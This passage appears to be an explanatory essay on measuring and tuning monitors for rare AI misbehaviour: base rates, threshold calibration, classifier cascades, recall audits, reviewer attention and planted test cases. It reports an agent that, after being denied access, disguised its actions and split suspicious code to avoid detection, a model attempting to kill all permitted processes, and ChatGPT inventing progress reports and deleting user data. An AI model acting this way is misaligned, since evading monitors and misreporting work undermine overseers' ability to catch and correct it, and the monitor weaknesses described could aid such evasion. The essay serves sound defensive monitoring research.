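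A perfect score in such a test is also weak evidence of how well a detector will work on rare behaviour. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on 200 answers that invented a public consensus and 200 that did not. A false positive rate of zero would give 100% precision at any base rate. But by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% after no false positives in 200 answers, which would mean a precision of about 6% at a base rate of one in 1,000.

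*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can use the harmless-looking steps in an agent's plan to predict if it will end in an unethical act. A monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and if at least 70% of its alerts are correct when 8% of plans are unethical. The 8% is the approximate share of malicious queries in collections of real chats, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave.

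None of the seven monitors in the main comparison met both conditions, because some flagged too many plans and others too few. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical plans, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alerts but missed 31% of unethical plans. The version of Qwen3-30B that doesn't reason before answering came closest, missing 27% with a precision of 89%. Its precision was higher than required, so a slightly lower threshold might have met both conditions, but it gave yes-or-no answers and had no threshold to adjust.

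The result is therefore less discouraging than it first appears, but the assumed base rate is generous. A monitor that catches 75% of positives can reach 70% precision at an 8% base rate with a false positive rate of 2.8%. It would need a false positive rate of about one in 311,000 to reach the same precision at a base rate of one in 100,000. Qwen3-30B's precision at that lower base rate would be about 0.1%.

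### Setting a threshold for very rare behaviour

To keep false positives very rare, a developer first has to measure how often they occur, and the reasoning behind the rule of three applies here too. Gao calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 independent negative examples, none of which triggers an alert. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 such examples, and the alert threshold must be at least as high as the highest score among them.

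Published tests are usually much smaller. When Alfano and colleagues ran their monitors on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of the monitors flagged none. They note that the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a monitor with that rate would have a precision of only about 0.8%, even if it caught every positive. One of Gao's experiments, with an agent using a web browser, had only 23 independent negatives. That was too few for any threshold to guarantee a false positive rate below even 10%, so the monitor raised no alerts despite an AUROC of 0.874.

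The harmless cases used to set a threshold must also resemble real traffic. In Gao's test of hidden instructions, thresholds meant to keep false positives below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. Rates that high would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in their validation data. It flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2.0% of harmless questions about security. A developer who calibrated on ordinary coding would get far more false alerts than expected if security researchers started using the product.

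Real traffic solves the problem of resemblance, but it is unlabelled. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 sessions contains three positives on average, and a good monitor gives these some of the highest scores. If the developer assumes that every session is harmless and sets the threshold at the highest score, that score may belong to a real positive.

If the sample used to set the threshold contains three hidden positives, the threshold is at least as high as the highest of their scores. A fourth positive from the same distribution has a one-in-four chance of scoring higher than all three, so the expected recall is at most 25%. Developers can avoid most of this loss of recall by reading the few dozen highest-scoring sessions and removing any real positives before setting the threshold, provided the readers can recognise the behaviour.

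### Using a second monitor to check the first

A cascade scores everything with a monitor that uses little compute, then checks whatever that monitor flags with one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first stage rejected the vast majority of negatives.

Suppose the monitor from the opening example is a probe, and a language model checks the probe's alerts with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows the results for a million sessions, ten of which contain the dangerous behaviour.

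| | Sessions the language model reads | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% |
| Language model alone | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 10,010 | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Cascade, shared false positives | 10,010 | 8.6 | 1,000 | 0.85% |

If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. The probe's ratio is 95 and the language model's is 900, so flags from both raise the odds that a session is harmful 85,500-fold. In the last row, the probe has already flagged every harmless session that the language model would wrongly flag. The cascade still saves money, but its precision is no better than the language model's alone. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Security* that a two-stage cascade collapses to one stage when the errors correlate.

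Two monitors will share false positives if both react to the same superficial feature, such as the vocabulary of a professional security tester. Developers should therefore measure the second monitor's false positive rate on sessions that the first one wrongly flagged, which also requires fewer labels than measuring the combined rate directly. Suppose the first monitor is a probe whose false positive rate is reliably 1%, and the second is a language model. The language model must flag fewer than 0.1% of the probe's false alerts to bring the combined rate below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 of those false alerts are enough to show this if the language model flags none of them, although collecting them still takes about 300,000 sessions.

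Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a cascade of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran it on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. A probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a language model classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 of the cases the probe passed on. The probe can flag this much traffic because its alerts lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

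The final decision uses a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores, rather than the classifier's score alone. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the scores of the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. This suggests that combining different kinds of monitor is better than combining similar ones. However, they measured the correlation on attempted attacks, so it doesn't show how often the probe and the classifier flag the same harmless conversation.

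When misbehaviour is rare, harmless traffic determines the cost of a monitor that sends only unclear cases to a language model. In *StepShield* (2026), simple rules check each step an agent takes and pass on the unclear ones. Raising the share of misbehaving agents from 1% to 20% only increased the share of steps passed on from 25.1% to 26.9%. At $0.0003 per language-model check, that is about $75 to $81 per million steps, compared with $300 if the model checked every step.

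Some cascades, including this one, send only uncertain cases to the second monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found that using a fine-tuned language model on the 40% of cases where their probe was least certain worked as well as using it on every case. But when the behaviour is very rare, most of the first monitor's confident alerts may also be false, so the second monitor should check those too.

### Combining evidence over time

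One alert is weak evidence, but several about the same session or account can be strong evidence. However, if a monitor flags a session whenever any message in it exceeds the threshold, each message adds another chance of a false alert. Failures become more likely with repeated queries in the same way. In Gao's example, a 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. For a session of 100 messages to have a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the rate per message would have to be about one in ten million. Alfano and colleagues avoid converting between the two rates by calibrating on whole sessions, some of which are very long.

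Averaging a probe's scores across tokens makes a single odd word less likely to trigger an alert. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment.

Counting alerts across an account can work even better. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone who misuses the model in half of their sessions. A monitor with the opening example's error rates scores 20 sessions from each account, and reviewers investigate accounts with at least five alerts. About 99% of misusers reach five alerts, compared with 1.4 in a million ordinary users. Among a million accounts, reviewers would therefore find about ten misusers and one or two ordinary users, a precision of 88%.

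This calculation assumes that false alerts are spread evenly among innocent users. If one user in 1,000 writes crime novels or tests security systems for a living, and the monitor wrongly flags 30% of those users' sessions, about 760 more innocent users per million will reach five alerts. Precision falls to about 1.3%, although the monitor's average false positive rate barely changes. Counting alerts also does not help against someone who needs only one successful session.

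*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when harm builds up gradually, but dangerous if the AI's next action could delete a database.

### Matching the response to the probability

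A weak alert can justify a mild response even when it does not justify a severe one. If responding to a real case is worth B, and responding to a harmless one does damage worth H, then responding is worthwhile when

precision > H/(H + B).

Suppose, for simplicity, that any response to a real case is worth $10,000. The other figures below are also invented.

| Response | Damage if the alert is false | Precision needed |
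|---|---|---|
| Save the session for later analysis | $0.01 | 0.0001% |
| Ask the user to confirm the agent's next action | $0.50 | 0.005% |
| Pause the session for a day | $20 | 0.2% |
| Close the account | $2,000 | 17% |

The monitor in the opening example has a precision of 0.095%, so its alerts would justify saving the session or asking for confirmation, but not pausing the session or closing the account. But these milder responses may prevent less harm. Asking for confirmation could stop an agent from deleting files by mistake, but it won't stop a user who wants the files deleted.

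OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, treats a flag as a reason for review, not proof that the agent disobeyed. The monitoring system either stops the conversation or only sends an alert, depending on how the application preserves the conversation's context. The agent keeps working while the system reviews its actions, so a harmful action may be complete before the system responds. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

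### When low precision is acceptable

Low precision may be a price worth paying if reviews are cheap and a missed case would be catastrophic. Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss from a real case, and r the chance that reviewing a true alert prevents the loss. A review is worthwhile when

precision × r × L > c.

At $5 per review, checking all 10,009.5 alerts in the opening example would cost about $50,000, or $5,300 for each real case. If reviews always prevent the loss, the monitor is worth using whenever the average loss from a real case is more than $5,300. For sabotage that would cost a company $1 million, a precision of 0.095% is good enough.

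The condition should hold for the extra alerts that a lower threshold adds, as well as for the average alert. Suppose the same monitor could catch 80% of positives with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% would add about 9,000 false alerts and 1.5 true ones, so each extra case would cost about $30,000 to find. If each case causes a loss of $10,000, the developer should keep the higher threshold, even though the average cost per case found at the lower one is $5,300. Gao describes a similar balance of benefits and costs, including the cost of running the monitor, but does not measure the cost of reviews or interrupted tasks.

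Even when reviewing alerts would be worthwhile in theory, there can be too many to review. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 25 million false alerts a day, which would take 125,000 people to read at 200 reviews per person per day. A company whose own agents run 10,000 sessions a day would get only about 100 false alerts from a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, so it could check every one.

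Reviewers' attention is a harder problem, because r may fall as precision falls. If Axelsson was right about how people respond to false alarms, a reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 alerts in a row may dismiss the real one too. If reviewers recognise only 30% of real cases, the break-even loss in the opening example rises from $5,300 to about $17,600. Reviewing alerts about a possible catastrophe would still be justified, but reviewers would miss most of the real cases the monitor flagged.

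## Finding out what a monitor misses

A developer can measure a monitor's precision by having people read a random sample of its alerts. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the number of positives among the unflagged sessions, where positives are even rarer than in the traffic as a whole.

### Why a random audit finds nothing

Suppose reviewers confirm 80 of a monitor's alerts as real, and the monitor misses another 20 cases among 10 million unflagged sessions. Its recall is 80%, but the developer knows only about the 80. If auditors read 10,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random, they will find

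20 × 10,000/10,000,000 = 0.02

missed cases on average, so about 98% of such audits find none. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with as many as 3,000 misses among the 10 million sessions. The audit therefore shows only that recall is probably above 2.6%. To estimate the number of misses to within 30%, auditors would have to read about 3.6 million sessions, or 18,000 days' work at 200 sessions a day.

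### Auditing the highest scores

Many missed cases may have scored just below the alert threshold. If half of the 20 misses are in the 1% of unflagged sessions with the highest scores, an audit of 10,000 sessions from that group finds one miss on average, 50 times as many as a random audit of the same size.

To estimate the total, auditors also have to sample the other 99% and weight the results. If group h contains N_h sessions, and auditors read n_h of them at random and find m_h misses, the estimate is

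total misses = Σ N_h × m_h/n_h.

| | Highest-scoring 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged sessions | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Actual misses | 10 | 10 |
| Sessions audited | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Misses found, on average | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weight of each miss found | 10 | 990 |
| Average contribution to the estimate | 10 | 10 |

The estimate is unbiased, since the average contributions add up to the true total of 20. But 99% of audits find no misses in the lower-scoring group, and their estimates average 10. The remaining 1% give estimates of about 1,000. Importance sampling has the same weakness when the proposal distribution rarely produces one kind of failure.

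If the monitor gives every missed case an ordinary score, the top 1% of sessions contains no more than 1% of the misses, and choosing sessions by score doesn't help. Even if an audit finds no misses in the lower-scoring group, that group could still contain about 3,000. A stratified audit therefore measures near misses well but barely lowers the upper bound on the total. Ranking the sessions with a different kind of monitor may help if it gives high scores to cases that get ordinary scores from the original monitor.

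Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε).

The estimate then weights each item by the inverse of that chance. The small constant ε lets even items with very low risk scores enter the sample. The company has run the system daily for over a year, with a language model labelling the items. Dobi and colleagues point out that a risk score that becomes less accurate can widen the confidence interval instead of biasing the estimate. If misses are extremely rare, however, the sample may contain no low-scoring positives, so the interval may not widen even though the score has become less accurate.

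Labelling mistakes also matter more in a weighted audit. In the example, wrongly counting one ordinary session from the lower-scoring group as a miss would add 990 to the estimate. When one of Pinterest's estimates changes suddenly, experts recheck the positives that influenced the estimate most.

### Comparing a monitor with employees' reports

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents shows that a developer may know little about a monitor's recall even when it covers almost all traffic. By March 2026, according to Tarre, the monitor had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of sessions. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review each session within 30 minutes of its end, and gave suspicious ones a category and a severity level. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, was not monitored.

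No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations (at most one in 10,000) triggered moderate alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from deliberate red-teaming. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to disguise its actions and split suspicious code into smaller steps, then switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI changed the agent's instructions, which made such incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

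The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and incidents that nobody had reported. If the reports were a random sample of all incidents, this would be a good test of recall. Catching 20 out of 20 reported incidents, for instance, would put recall above 86% with 95% confidence.

But employees can report only what they notice, and the incidents they notice are probably also easier for the monitor to detect. For example, 40 of 100 incidents might be obvious and 60 subtle. If the monitor catches all the obvious ones and six of the subtle ones, while employees report only obvious ones, the monitor will have caught every reported incident but only 46% of all incidents. The comparison therefore doesn't show what share of all incidents the monitor catches. It could still have exposed a serious weakness if the monitor had missed a reported incident, and the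 incidents that only the monitor caught show that it adds something to employees' vigilance.

OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure what share of misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers this test easier than real use in several respects. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, but it could have missed a few real cases if its recall is low.

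Another way to test a monitor is to replay known incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity.

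One of those misses was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. A reviewer who gave more weight to the attempt than to the outcome might have rated it as more severe. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay did not independently test recall on new kinds of misbehaviour.

By October 2026, OpenAI's system for detecting misalignment had four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. If a later layer receives only what an earlier one passes on, auditors need to sample the sessions each layer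 dismissed to tell which layer missed a case.

### Looking for unhappy users

An audit can also start from signs that something went wrong for the user. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, did this without having to specify the kinds of failure in advance. Language models found ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assessed whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and grouped the problems they found into common themes.

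Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to do work in the background, which it could not do, and invented reports of its progress. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the problem became clear only when the user complained about losing data. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which is some evidence that it detects real patterns.

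A twofold increase is useful for discovery but too small to make an audit much more efficient. If the user's mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and those conversations were twice as likely as the rest to contain violations, they would contain only about 18% of all violations. More capable judges found more of the problems in a labelled test set, but Sheahan had deliberately made problems more common in that set than they are in real traffic, where the judges' precision would therefore be lower.

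This method is also weakest for some of the most serious failures. Someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to be upset, and a user who doesn't notice sabotage won't react to it. Sheahan calls it fortunate that one possible scam was found, because the judge noticed it only through the distress in the messages the user wanted ChatGPT to rewrite.

### How rarity affects human reviewers

Audits and alert reviews depend on people recognising positives. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of trials. Participants missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

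Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity may not explain all of these misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. In breast cancer screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Auditors in the example above would encounter one missed case per 500,000 unflagged sessions. Reading transcripts differs from searching images, but it would be optimistic to assume that auditors would stay alert at that rate.

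This can bias an estimate of a monitor's recall even if the sampling is perfect. Suppose auditors miss 7% of positives in a balanced training exercise but 30% in the real audit. If the developer corrects for a 7% miss rate, their estimate of how many cases the monitor missed will be about a quarter too low.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people more willing to call something a positive. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people more often judged neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they more often judged ambiguous proposals to be unethical.

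Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, explain that feedback helps determine which effect rarity has. People who are told after each answer whether they were right learn that targets are rare and become more reluctant to report one. People without feedback or other knowledge of the base rate may instead widen their definition of a target, especially if the category is vague. In their experiment, novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells, whose share fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells when they had feedback, though the change was smaller for the professionals, and showed little or no such change without it.

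People who review AI behaviour could be vulnerable to both effects. They usually know that serious cases are rare, which encourages misses. They also rarely learn whether they were right to dismiss a case, and "misaligned" is a vaguer category than "gun". If their definition of "misaligned" widens as models improve, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall more slowly than the true rate. Developers can check for this by occasionally giving reviewers old cases again to see whether their judgements have changed. Lyu and colleagues consider the low-prevalence effect the more consistent of the two.

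### Whether AI graders have the same problem

A language model that reads each session in a separate prompt has no memory of the previous thousand harmless ones, so they cannot make it less attentive or gradually shift its standards. But developers sometimes put many items in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found that the other items in the prompt can affect the verdict on each one.

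Xie and Alanwar gave five small open models 2,000 items for each of three tasks, in batches of 25. On two of the tasks, judging harmful comments and grading short answers, shuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions. That was at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial edits, such as rewording the instructions, changed. Both the text of the other items and the model's own earlier verdicts contributed to the changes. The AUROC stayed close to that of grading each item alone, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would not have noticed the problem. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time.

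That experiment did not test rarity itself. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, came closer by having language models select relevant studies for five research reviews. Telling the models how common relevant studies were had little influence and did not clearly improve performance. Batching the studies changed the models' behaviour more, and the changes varied with the share of relevant studies, but the reviews may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Both experiments are reasons to test a grader with the same batch size and mix of cases as in real use, though neither shows that AI graders share the human tendency to miss rare targets or widen a category.

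### Planting known positives

Airports in many countries plant test cases among real ones. The screening system adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. If the screener spots the image, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Supervisors can then measure each screener's recall and provide more training when it falls too low.

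An AI developer can similarly add sessions with known misbehaviour to the monitor's input, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the monitor and reviewers together catch 160 of 200 planted cases, their combined recall on those cases is 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. With a combined recall of r, the estimated number of missed real cases is

confirmed real cases × (1 − r)/r.

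With 80 confirmed cases, this gives 20 misses, as in the audit example. The developer needs only 200 planted sessions instead of millions of random ones, but has to assume that the monitor catches real cases as often as planted ones. If its recall on real cases is only 40%, it has missed 120.

Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues had students search for letters that appeared in a small share of displays. Adding displays with known targets, and showing the students where those targets were, increased the share of other targets they found. In a version with eye tracking, that share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, mainly because students more often looked at the target. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. In an earlier test, bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms as well as hits,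 but Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms.

The improvement was limited to the kind of target that was planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but only one letter was planted, they became no better at finding the other. Reviewers who often see planted cases of agents deleting files might therefore get better at spotting deletions but not at spotting subtle deception. Developers should plant many kinds of misbehaviour and report recall for each kind.

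A picture of a gun is a fairly good substitute for a real gun in a bag, but it is harder to imitate a model that misbehaves without being told to. The probes that easily recognised lies told on instruction did much worse on spontaneous ones, and a monitor could have the same weakness. Planting copies of real incidents is less artificial, but someone has already detected these incidents, so they may be easier to catch than the ones everyone has missed.
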